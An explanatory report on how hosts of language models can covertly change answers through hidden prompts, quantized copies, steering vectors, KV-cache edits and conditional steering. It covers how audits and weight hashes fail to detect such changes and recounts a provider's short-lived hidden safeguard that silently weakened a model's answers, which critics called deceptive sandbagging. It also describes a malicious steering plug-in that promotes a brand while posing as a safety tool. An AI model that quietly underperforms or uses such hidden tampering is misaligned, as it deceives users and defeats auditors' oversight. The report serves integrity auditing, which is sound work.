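# How AI providers can covertly alter a hosted language model's answers, and how such changes can be detected or ruled out

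## What happens inside a hosted model between the prompt and the answer?

A hosted language model is a large language model that runs on a provider's servers rather than the customer's own. The customer sends text over the internet, through a website or a programming interface (an API), and receives text back. The provider controls everything in between, and the customer sees almost none of it. This includes which model runs, what instructions it receives besides the customer's, what happens to the numbers inside it while it runs, and what happens to its output before the customer receives it.

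Information security separates three properties of a system. Confidentiality keeps sensitive information secret, availability keeps the system working when people need it, and integrity keeps data authentic and uncorrupted. A provider that quietly biases its model's answers can leave confidentiality and availability intact, since the question can stay private and the service can respond promptly. *AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applies integrity to AI, defining it as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. The report concentrates on attackers who train hidden behaviour into a model. A provider authorizes the changes it makes to its own service, so under this definition the objection to them is their secrecy.

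Whether a change is secret depends on what the provider has disclosed, which this report calls the specification. The specification in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a method for checking hosted models, covers the model's architecture and weights, its numerical precision, the settings for choosing words and the random seed. A customer worried about slanted advice would also want it to cover the hidden prompts and the safeguards. An auditor is anyone who checks the service against the specification, whether a customer, a researcher or an appointed third party. An integrity attack is a deliberate, undisclosed departure from the specification that changes the answers.

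### Who runs the model

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic serve their own models without releasing the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. An outsider therefore cannot run the same model and compare its answers with the hosted version's. The company may or may not let an independent auditor inspect the model.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as those in the DeepSeek and Qwen families, but running the model can require a lot of hardware. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) notes that the smallest unit in one official deployment guide for the Kimi K2 model comprises 16 GPUs. Many customers therefore rent the model from a third-party host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 29 providers on one Chinese platform in late 2025, of which 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. The shared name doesn't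 guarantee that these hosts run the model in the same way. Hosts often quantize a model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision to save money, and *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) warns that even two endpoints with the same quantization label can differ sharply in accuracy. Because the weights are public, an auditor with enough hardware can compare a host's answers with a reference run, a trusted execution of the specified model on the same input, which isn't possible with a secret model.

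A router or reseller may also stand between the customer and the host, forwarding each request to whichever host is cheapest or fastest. Li and colleagues calculate that routing would have cut the cost of one Qwen model by 37.8% compared with buying from its developer, though they do not claim that the answers would have been equally good. The customer must also trust this intermediary. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, reports that some hosts, notably ones reached through the router OpenRouter, may serve lower-precision versions of models without explicitly disclosing it. A router can rewrite the request, pick the host and edit the reply, but it cannot alter the computation on the host's machines, as the host can.

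### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks, "Which vacuum cleaner should I buy, the Alder or the Birch?" (Both are invented.) The API call names a model, and the provider's software passes the call to one of its machines, but nothing in the call forces the software to use the named model. The reply also carries a model name, but the provider fills in that field, so Wu and colleagues treat such names as claims. The provider could use the same name for an older version, a cheaper substitute or a quantized copy, on all requests or only some.

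Next the provider may add its own system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's message, even if an API customer has already written one. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API and got the right answer, which a model cannot know from its training. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the right date in French. According to the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer told four models in February 2026 to behave as though the date were 6 February. Three complied, but GPT-5 mini answered 12 February and cited a system message that the developer had not written.

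These additions look harmless, but a provider could just as easily add a sentence in favour of the Birch. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, another thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply on the company's behalf confirmed that it appended a sentence about the knowledge cutoff to customers' system messages for GPT-4o mini, an older model, and called the failure to document this "a miss". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises further transparency when the company adapts a model's behaviour in significant ways, for instance through system messages, but it makes this promise for first-party products such as ChatGPT and does not extend it to API customers.

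The server now splits the provider's and customer's combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, an open-source serving engine, handles a request. The engine tokenizes the prompt, queues the request, schedules it alongside others, runs the model, picks a token, and repeats until the answer is complete.

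Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. If x is the vector on entering a block of layers, then:

x′ = x + attention(x)
x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Here MLP stands for a small network that processes each token separately. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) sets out this arithmetic in notes on Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Bau Lab, a research group, credits Anthropic's paper with introducing the name "residual stream" for the running total. The numbers the model computes while processing a request are its activations. They depend on the request's text, whereas the weights are the same for every customer. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, whoever runs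 the code can add another term, such as a steering vector, which is a direction that makes some behaviour more or less likely. The customer would see no trace of it except in the answer.

Attention incorporates information from earlier tokens into each token's representation. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for each position. It compares the current position's query with its own key and those of all earlier positions, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example with the three tokens "refund", "order" and "please", in which "please" puts 30.9% of its weight on "refund", 44.0% on "order" and 25.1% on itself.

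The engine stores the conversation's keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. It can also reuse them across requests that begin with the same text. In vLLM, Gordic explains, the engine finds reusable blocks by a label that it computes from the tokens and some optional metadata. The label does not depend on the stored keys and values, so it would stay the same if a cache entry were altered. The change would affect every later token that attends to that entry.

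After the last layer the engine takes the vector at the final position, h, and turns it into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = Wh + b

W is a matrix of weights with one row per token, and b is a list of fixed offsets. The scores z are called logits. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy case with four candidate tokens and h = (1.0, 0.5), relabelled here to fit the vacuum cleaner example. "Alder" has the row (2.0, 1.0) and no offset, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The logits for "Both", "Birch" and "Neither" are 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%.

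If the engine samples, meaning it draws each token at random according to the probabilities, about one answer in seven will therefore still open with "Birch", even though "Alder" is more probable. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead. A setting called temperature controls how closely sampling resembles greedy decoding. In the same toy case, "Alder" gets 86.9% at temperature 0.5 and 45.3% at temperature 2. The customer may request a temperature, but the provider's code applies it, and that code can also forbid tokens outright. vLLM sets the logits of disallowed tokens to minus infinity to force an answer into a required format, and the same operation could block "Birch". The engine adds each chosen token to the context before computing the next one, so changing a single early word can decide the recommendation.

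The finished text may still pass through filters that block or rewrite it. According to *Chat*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's APIs, a response includes the text, a model name, token counts and a reason for stopping, which is "content_filter" if the company's filters caused it to omit content. Customers can also request log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Another field, the system fingerprint, represents the servers' configuration, but OpenAI now marks it as deprecated. The provider reports all of this itself, and none of it includes activations. If the provider had changed the activations, even honestly reported log-probabilities would only describe the changed model. *compar:IA* likewise concedes that it cannot verify whether a proprietary model's reply comes from the model alone or also from pre-processing,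 post-processing, routing or tools.

| Where the answer can change | What the provider can do there | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Send the request to another model or version | A model name that the provider fills in |
| Prompt | Add, remove or rewrite instructions | Nothing, unless the model repeats them |
| Weights | Serve a quantized or retrained copy | Nothing directly |
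| Activations | Add to the residual stream or edit the KV cache | Nothing directly |
| Token choice | Change the temperature, mask or boost tokens | Perhaps the log-probabilities of the top tokens |
| Finished text | Block, cut or rewrite the answer | Perhaps a stop reason |

### Why a hash of the weights is not enough

Checking a host's weight file can establish at best that the host holds the right file, not that the file produced a given answer. The check uses a cryptographic hash, a short digest that changes if even one bit of the file changes. A host of an open-weight model could publish the hash of its copy, and anyone could compare it with the hash of the developer's release. But the host could have copied the developer's hash without holding the file, or it could keep the file on disk and use something else to produce its answers.

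A host that loads the right file can still change the model's answers through the code that runs it. In vLLM, as Gordic describes it, the engine builds the model's architecture in code, loads the weights into it at start-up, and then runs the code on each request. Anything the code adds while it runs is not in the file. In the toy case, if the code adds (−1.5, 1.0) to h just before the multiplication, W and b stay the same, and so does their hash. But the logit of "Alder" drops from 2.5 to 0.5 and that of "Birch" rises from 1.0 to 1.25. "Birch" now leads with a probability of about 43%, up from 14%, and "Alder" has fallen to 20%.

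To rule out such an addition, an auditor needs evidence about the computation itself. One source is remote attestation, in which a processor signs a statement about which software it has loaded. Another is to repeat the computation and compare the results, though these can differ even when the provider hasn't cheated.

### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store most numbers inside a model with a limited number of significant digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice, so its total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.008 rounds to 1.01. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a more extreme example from ordinary computer arithmetic, in which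 (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1.

Honest servers change the order of additions all the time. They process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the customer can neither see nor control. Thinking Machines Lab identifies this as the main reason the same question can get different answers even under greedy decoding. Different chips and software versions add further variation. These small differences between honest runs are called numerical noise.

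The noise usually does no harm, because the most likely token stays the most likely. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can reverse their order, and all the text that follows may diverge (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). If "Alder" and "Birch" were nearly tied, an honest provider's model could recommend one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of one Qwen model on the same input produced 80 different outputs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reviews measurements across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, in which accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9% and reasoning models diverged on practically every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

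An auditor who insisted on identical text would thus constantly accuse honest providers. Auditors have to tolerate some variation, and a provider that knows how much they allow can try to keep a change within that limit. Thinking Machines Lab wrote versions of the basic operations whose results do not depend on batch size. On a single type of device, these remove the variation but make matrix multiplication roughly 20% slower. Results still differ between chip architectures, so an auditor whose hardware does not match the provider's must still allow for some variation.

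## Has a provider ever said it would secretly steer its own model?

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would covertly make one of its models less helpful to customers developing the most advanced language models. It named steering vectors among the methods it might use. Anthropic intended this change to make some answers worse, unlike OpenAI's hidden date and undocumented sentence about the knowledge cutoff, which only added information to the prompt. Anthropic gave up the secrecy within two days, after heavy criticism.

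### What Anthropic announced

The announcement came in a system card, a document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards for a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 9 June, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with the same weights. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners and Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, to the general public.

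Most of the extra safeguards were visible from the start. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked requests for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In the launch post, quoted by open-model researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic promised to inform users whenever this happened and said that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback.

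According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, Anthropic described a fourth safeguard only in section 1.5 of the card, not in the launch post. Anthropic has since replaced that text, but other sources quote the original. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes its figures most fully. The safeguard applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train a large model or designing chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively and without notifying the user. Willison believed that Anthropic had never announced a silent intervention of this kind before.

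Anthropic listed three example methods: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). PEFT trains a small number of weights, often as an add-on that leaves the original weight file unchanged.

Some press accounts describe a different mechanism. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* gives a similar account. Both contradict the original card, in which Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model" for these requests; only the visible safeguards switched models.

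Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The rate for those organizations could be much higher. If together they sent 1% of all Fable requests, about 3% of their requests would get a weakened answer. If they sent only 0.1%, about 30% would.

Anthropic's stated reason was a concern from its February 2026 Risk Report that its models might speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were the ones most willing to break the terms. Mowshowitz's review of the card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), reports a later clarification that the main targets were foreign adversaries.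 He notes that terms of service and account bans are almost useless against them.

### The backlash and the reversal

Criticism began within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected much of it for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Many critics objected to the secrecy. They expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them that it wouldn't. Lambert called the policy "appalling" and wrote on Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for the other domains.

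Other critics doubted the motive. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He argued that the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the case of people who see AI safety as a pretext for monopoly. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks it is legitimate for a company to stop customers from using its product to build competitors, whether for commercial or safety reasons, and objects only to how Anthropic did it.

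Critics also feared that the restrictions would stop academics from benchmarking the model or using it for AI research in the public interest, according to *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (Understanding AI).

According to Understanding AI, Anthropic backed down on the evening of Wednesday 10 June. A spokesperson apologized and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company kept the limit on frontier LLM development but made it visible. The spokesperson also warned that the classifiers might flag more harmless requests by mistake.

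The revised card of 11 June describes what now happens when a classifier fires. In Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 takes over and the user gets a notice. In the standard API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a category. Developers can opt in to automatic fallback, and the response then records the switch. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back, and the software logs an event each time.

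Anthropic lists the related edits in the changelog. It rewrote section 1.5 and removed a footnote, which it said was no longer relevant, about the alignment properties of models running with the hidden safeguards. It also deleted the word "further" from a passage on mitigations, because the LLM safeguard no longer differed in kind from the others. It kept a section on how the hidden version had affected the model's apparent welfare, but relabelled it as a description of a safeguard no longer in use. The current card therefore still shows that a hidden version existed, but no longer includes Anthropic's original description of it to customers or the traffic estimate.

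In a note added to his post on 11 June, Lambert welcomed the quick change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), was glad Anthropic had removed the invisible part but would have preferred it to drop this category of refusals entirely.

Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Its *System Card* (2026) opens by giving biology and cybersecurity as examples of the domains that Anthropic's safeguards restrict. A review of that card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, describes Fable 5.1 as Mythos 5.1 with classifiers on top. Neither description mentions frontier LLM development, so they don't show whether the limit still applies or in what form.

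### Was there a case for hiding it?

Anthropic argued in its defence that a notice helps people get around the limit. In a statement from its developer account, which the forum user frb copied in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to get right. It said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

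If a rival lab asks Fable 5 to fix its training code and receives a notice that Opus 4.8 has answered, the lab can reword the request, split it into smaller pieces or remove the telltale terms until the notice stops appearing. Mowshowitz says this gives everyone "an oracle" on what the classifier catches. The provider has to make the classifier much broader to compensate, so it catches more innocent requests. If the limit is hidden, the lab has to judge from the code's quality whether the classifier fired, which is harder because Fable sometimes writes bad code anyway.

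Broad classifiers do flag harmless questions. On 10 June a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was sent to the weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer. That was presumably the biology safeguard, which had always been visible, but Anthropic was hoping to avoid the same kind of mistake by hiding the new safeguard.

But Anthropic had announced the policy, which weakened the secrecy this argument depends on. From 9 June, any rival lab that read the card knew to check Fable's work. Training code is also fairly easy to check, since the lab can run it and compare its speed and results with code from another model. A student or small company with an odd result would have the same suspicion but fewer ways to resolve it.

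Mowshowitz accepts the reasoning behind the hidden limit but concludes that Anthropic should never have used it, because users will worry about far more answers than it affects. Even if only 0.03% of queries trigger the safeguard, he argues, users may wonder about 3% of their queries and about every strange answer on machine learning. The 3% is illustrative, not measured, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact figure. Users who know that hidden limits exist, but see no notice when one applies, can't tell which answers to distrust and may distrust them all. He would therefore prefer a visible switch to Opus 4.8, even in ten times as many cases.

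Both Anthropic and outside testers can count how often a visible fallback occurs during a benchmark. In the card's results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable's trials hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8, which partly explains the gap. With a hidden limit, an outside tester would see only a lower score and might conclude that the model was worse than it was.

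A hidden limit could also weaken a check that Anthropic relies on. In the card, Anthropic considers the risk that Claude might, on its own initiative, undermine research at another AI developer. One mitigating factor, which Anthropic rates as weak, is that the developer's staff would probably notice clumsy or inexplicable actions. If the staff knew that Anthropic might be degrading Claude's answers on purpose, they could attribute such actions to Anthropic and would have less reason to suspect the model.

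One of Mowshowitz's points in Anthropic's favour is that every AI company already inhibits some outputs in ways that users cannot see, mostly through training. The comparison is fair but limited, because training changes the model for everyone, so an outside tester gets the same inhibited model as any other customer. Fable's hidden limit applied only to certain requests, so a tester who sent only other requests would never have encountered it.

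### The conflict with Claude's Constitution

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's published statement of the values it trains Claude to have. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an article by the research organization Forethought, quotes the constitution's guidance that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability while appearing to try.

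The Constitution therefore allows Claude to hold back if it says so. The hidden safeguard would have given the customer a deliberately weakened answer with no such warning. Forethought calls this "plausibly" a violation of the commitment. The hedge is reasonable, because Anthropic could reply that the Constitution governs Claude's own choices, and that a model isn't choosing to deceive anyone when its developer has altered its prompt or its activations. That reply might clear Claude, but the customer, who relies on the Constitution to predict what the service will do, would still get a sandbagged answer.

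Forethought concludes more broadly that training a model to behave well cannot by itself guarantee how the deployed system behaves. A company could train a model to be honest and pass every honesty test, then make it less honest on its own servers whenever a classifier detected a sensitive question. It could likewise make an impartial model favour one company or government, and only for a particular group of users or a single person. Forethought adds that once a company has the tools and skills for such interventions, governments could pressure it to use them for other purposes. Forethought wants companies to publish standards for their whole deployed systems, not just their models.

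Anthropic's case is much milder than these hypothetical ones because the company disclosed the policy and aimed it at a narrow kind of request. Gizmodo's *Anthropic apologizes for one of the guardrails on its Fable 5 model* describes the card as upfront. But Anthropic disclosed only that some answers would be worse, and customers could not find out which ones.

### What Anthropic has not disclosed

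Anthropic has not said which method it used, and because it introduced its three examples with "such as", it may have used one it didn't list. In the section on model welfare, Anthropic says that the initial safeguards "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". This description fits steering vectors or a PEFT add-on somewhat better than it fits a rewritten prompt, but it isn't conclusive.

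Anthropic also hasn't said how much worse the answers became. The closest evidence is in the same section, where it reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. These led to what it calls apparent distress in the model, similar to a pattern it had earlier named "answer thrashing". Anthropic then tracked signs of distress in the model's behaviour and, using small detectors called probes, in its activations. With the launched version, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without the safeguard. These results don't show how many errors a customer would have found in the code.

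The detector's error rate is also unknown, and Anthropic has not described how the detector worked. It has described its cybersecurity safeguard, in which a probe reads Claude's activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model that helps decide whether to block the conversation. For the hidden safeguard, Anthropic gave only its estimate that 0.03% of traffic would be affected, which includes any traffic flagged by mistake. If only a third of the affected traffic had come from frontier LLM development, two out of three weakened answers would have gone to people Anthropic did not mean to restrict. Anthropic could still have truthfully claimed very few false positives, because they would have made up only 0.02% of all traffic.

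Anthropic has not published a count of the requests it altered. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* says the company "had planned" the degradation, but in the revised card Anthropic refers to the version of the safeguards "we launched", which suggests that the safeguard was live for a day or two. Mowshowitz saw many people on Twitter claim confidently that the true rate must have been far above 0.03%, but no one outside the company could check this without Anthropic's records.

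## How can a provider change the computation without touching the weights or the prompt?

A provider can use a steering vector, a list of numbers that its code adds to the model's activations while the model is answering. Of the three methods that Anthropic named for its hidden limit on Fable 5, only steering vectors require no change to the prompt and no new or altered weights. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Noise Out, Bias In* that an audit of the weight file or the prompts alone will therefore not detect them.

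Much of the research on steering aims to understand models or improve them, for example by making them more honest, but researchers also recognized the security risk early. *Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024) describes an attacker who steers an open-weight model and then offers it to the public through an API. Because steering leaves the prompt unchanged, the attacker has no altered prompt to hide from users.

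### Finding a direction and adding it

Steering depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of a language model's activations. If one direction corresponds to flattery, moving the activations along it should make the model more flattering. To find such a direction, the provider runs the model on texts that differ in the relevant behaviour and in as little else as possible.

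*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) did this with a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. But two prompts always differ in more than one way, so a single pair gives a noisy direction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs. Both texts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and the other with the letter of its opposite. The researchers recorded the residual stream at that letter, h⁺ or h⁻, and averaged the differences over all N pairs:

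v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

This is the same as subtracting one group's mean from the other's. Accidental differences between the texts tend to cancel out, leaving the behaviour in which the groups consistently differ. Producing a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

In the vacuum cleaner example, the provider could collect texts that recommend the Birch and similar texts that recommend the Alder. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and that the means were (0.9, 0.1) for the Birch texts and (0.3, 0.9) for the Alder texts. The steering vector v would be (0.6, −0.8). While the model answers a customer, the provider's code replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

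h′ = h + a·v

where a is the strength. If h is (1.0, 0.5) and a is 2, then h′ is (2.2, −1.1). Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the operation is the same. The remaining layers compute the answer from h′ instead of h.

Panickssery and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B Chat with strengths of −1, 0 and +1, and measured the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. For hallucination, subtracting the vector lowered this probability from 54% to 42%, and adding it raised it to 78%. For survival instinct, adding the vector raised it from 35% to 63%. The method doesn't work for every behaviour. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the probability from 63% to 60% instead of raising it.

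A customer who suspects bias might write a system prompt telling the model to be impartial, but steering can outweigh such instructions. In the same experiment, a system prompt discouraging survival instinct lowered the score to 26%. Adding the vector raised it to 54%, slightly above the 52% reached without steering when the prompt encouraged survival instinct. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. They used a system prompt to tell the model to deflect questions about its own mistakes, then steered it towards honesty. At the best layers, steering substantially restored the model's honesty despite the prompt, with scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100.

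### What the layer and the strength do

The choice of layer matters because different layers represent different things. Early layers mostly encode features of individual words, so adding a direction for a behaviour there has little effect. If the code adds the vector very late, few layers remain to turn it into a coherent answer. The best layers are usually in between. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and got the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, Herbster and colleagues got the best results at layer 26 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion.

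Steering at a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering at all. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) steered five models towards answers that matched six chosen personas. Without steering, the smallest Qwen model gave the matching answer a probability of 64.3%. Steering at the layer that best separated the two groups of texts lowered this to 61.1%, while a version of the paper's own selection rule gave 71.8% with one layer and 79.7% with three. In a larger Qwen model, which started at 85.2%, no choice of a single layer raised the probability above 85.9%. All these tests used a steering strength of 1, so stronger steering might have achieved more.

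The strength determines how far the activations move, and a negative strength reverses the effect. If the strength is too high, the text becomes repetitive or incoherent, which limits how much a provider can change without customers noticing. The strength can also vary during an answer. Hashmi and colleagues did this with diffusion language models, which predict each word several times before settling on it. After each prediction, their code checked how likely the desired answer had become and adjusted the strength accordingly.

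### A two-option example

Suppose the model's answer has to begin with either "Alder" or "Birch", with logits of 2.0 and 1.0. When there are only two options, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits:

P(Alder) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.0 − 1.0)) = 73%

"Birch" gets the other 27%. Now suppose that each unit of steering strength lowers the difference by 0.5.

| Strength a | Difference in logits | Alder | Birch |
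|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 0.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| 4 | −1.0 | 27% | 73% |

At a strength of 3, steering lowers the difference by 1.5, and the model usually recommends the Birch. A customer who asks once and is told to buy the Birch learns very little about whether the model was steered, since the unsteered model would also recommend it about a quarter of the time. Under greedy decoding, the model switches from always recommending the Alder to always recommending the Birch when the strength passes 2.

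The example assumes that the difference in logits changes in proportion to the steering strength. If the code adds the vector right before the final multiplication, as in the earlier toy case, the assumption holds exactly, because the logits are a linear function of the last activation. If it adds the vector at an earlier layer, the layers in between can distort the effect. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B by measuring the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two opposite answers, which corresponds to the difference in logits here. It changed roughly linearly at low strengths and levelled off at high ones. Proportionality is therefore a reasonable approximation for weak steering but would overstate the effect of strong steering.

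The same push has much less effect on a question where the model is confident. If the model had favoured the Alder with a probability of 99%, lowering the difference by 1.5 would only reduce that to 96%. Steering changes answers most when the options are nearly tied, such as which of two similar products to buy. Even without steering, answers to such questions vary the most from one run to the next, so they are poor evidence of tampering.

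### Removing, clamping and switching

A provider can also remove a direction instead of adding one. If r is a direction scaled to length 1, then r·h measures how much of it the activation contains, and the code subtracts exactly that amount:

h′ = h − (r·h) r

In the two-number example, v already has length 1, so r can be (0.6, −0.8). The activation (1.0, 0.5) has a component of 0.2 along r, and removing it leaves (0.88, 0.66). The activation no longer contains any distinction between Birch texts and Alder texts that lay along r. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this operation at every layer and every token, using a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. Adding the direction instead made Gemma 7B decline to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

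Another variant uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to break activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction d and, for each token, a level of activity f. Some features correspond to recognizable topics or styles. Clamping a feature means holding its activity at a chosen value c, whatever the text says:

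h′ = h + (c − f) d

If c is 5, the code adds 5d when the feature is inactive, but only d when its activity is already 4. Clamping therefore brings the feature to a set level, while plain steering adds the same amount every time. With ready-made features, the provider also doesn't have to write contrasting texts. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a steering toolkit that can fetch such features from Neuronpedia, an online collection.

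Conditional steering combines any of these operations with a detector. The detector gives each request a score s, and the code steers only if the score exceeds a threshold τ:

h′ = h + g·a·v, where g = 1 if s > τ and g = 0 otherwise

The detector might be a probe that reads the activations, a separate model that reads the text, or a check of which account sent the request. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. The vacuum cleaner question scores 0.9, so the code steers the answer. A question about Roman history scores 0.1 and gets the same answer the unsteered model would have given. Lowering the threshold catches more shopping questions but also more unrelated ones, the same trade-off Anthropic faced with its classifiers.

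In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a malicious plug-in of this kind. A small network reads the model's activations, and the size of its output determines which of two vectors the plug-in adds to them. One vector promotes a brand when a user asks for shopping advice. The other makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, which is the plug-in's advertised function. A reviewer who tested only that function would find that it works.

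A provider may also steer conditionally for an innocent reason, to limit damage to the model's general abilities. Herbster and colleagues compared constant steering with methods that changed only the tokens that fell below a threshold on the honesty direction, and the selective methods did less damage.

### When steering is the same as changing a weight

A layer usually ends with a linear step, in which it multiplies some vector u by a matrix W and may add a fixed list of numbers b, the bias. Adding a steering vector to the result gives

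(Wu + b) + a·v = Wu + (b + a·v)

The right-hand side describes a layer with no steering but a different bias. If b is (0.1, 0.2) and a·v is (1.2, −1.6), a provider could store (1.3, −1.4) as the bias and run ordinary code. Apart from rounding, every later number in the computation would be the same as with steering, and so would the answers. Many models have no bias in their layers, but a provider could add one. Xu, Wu and colleagues use this identity to analyse steering and fine-tuning in one mathematical framework.

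Adding a vector in code matches adding a bias only if the code adds the same vector at every token, including those in the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues steered only the tokens after the user's prompt, which a bias can't exactly reproduce because it acts on all tokens alike.

Removing a direction also has an exact counterpart in the weights. Arditi and colleagues edit every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

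W′ = W − r rᵀ W

Here rᵀ is r written as a row. The new matrix produces the same output as the old one, minus any component along r. If they also edit the biases in this way, nothing in the model adds a component along r, so the run-time code has nothing left to remove. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) calls the two forms "mathematically identical in effect" but associates them with different threats, because the run-time form requires control of the running software and the weight edit requires a lasting change to the weights.

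Because of this equivalence, a provider can put the same behaviour in either the weights file or the code that runs the model. If the model is open-weight, comparing hashes would expose an altered bias in the file but miss the same vector in the code. A reference run with the original weights could expose either change, since both produce the same altered activations. If the weights are secret, the developer could build the vector into them before publishing a hash. The hash would then match every time, but it would confirm only that the developer was still using the biased weights.

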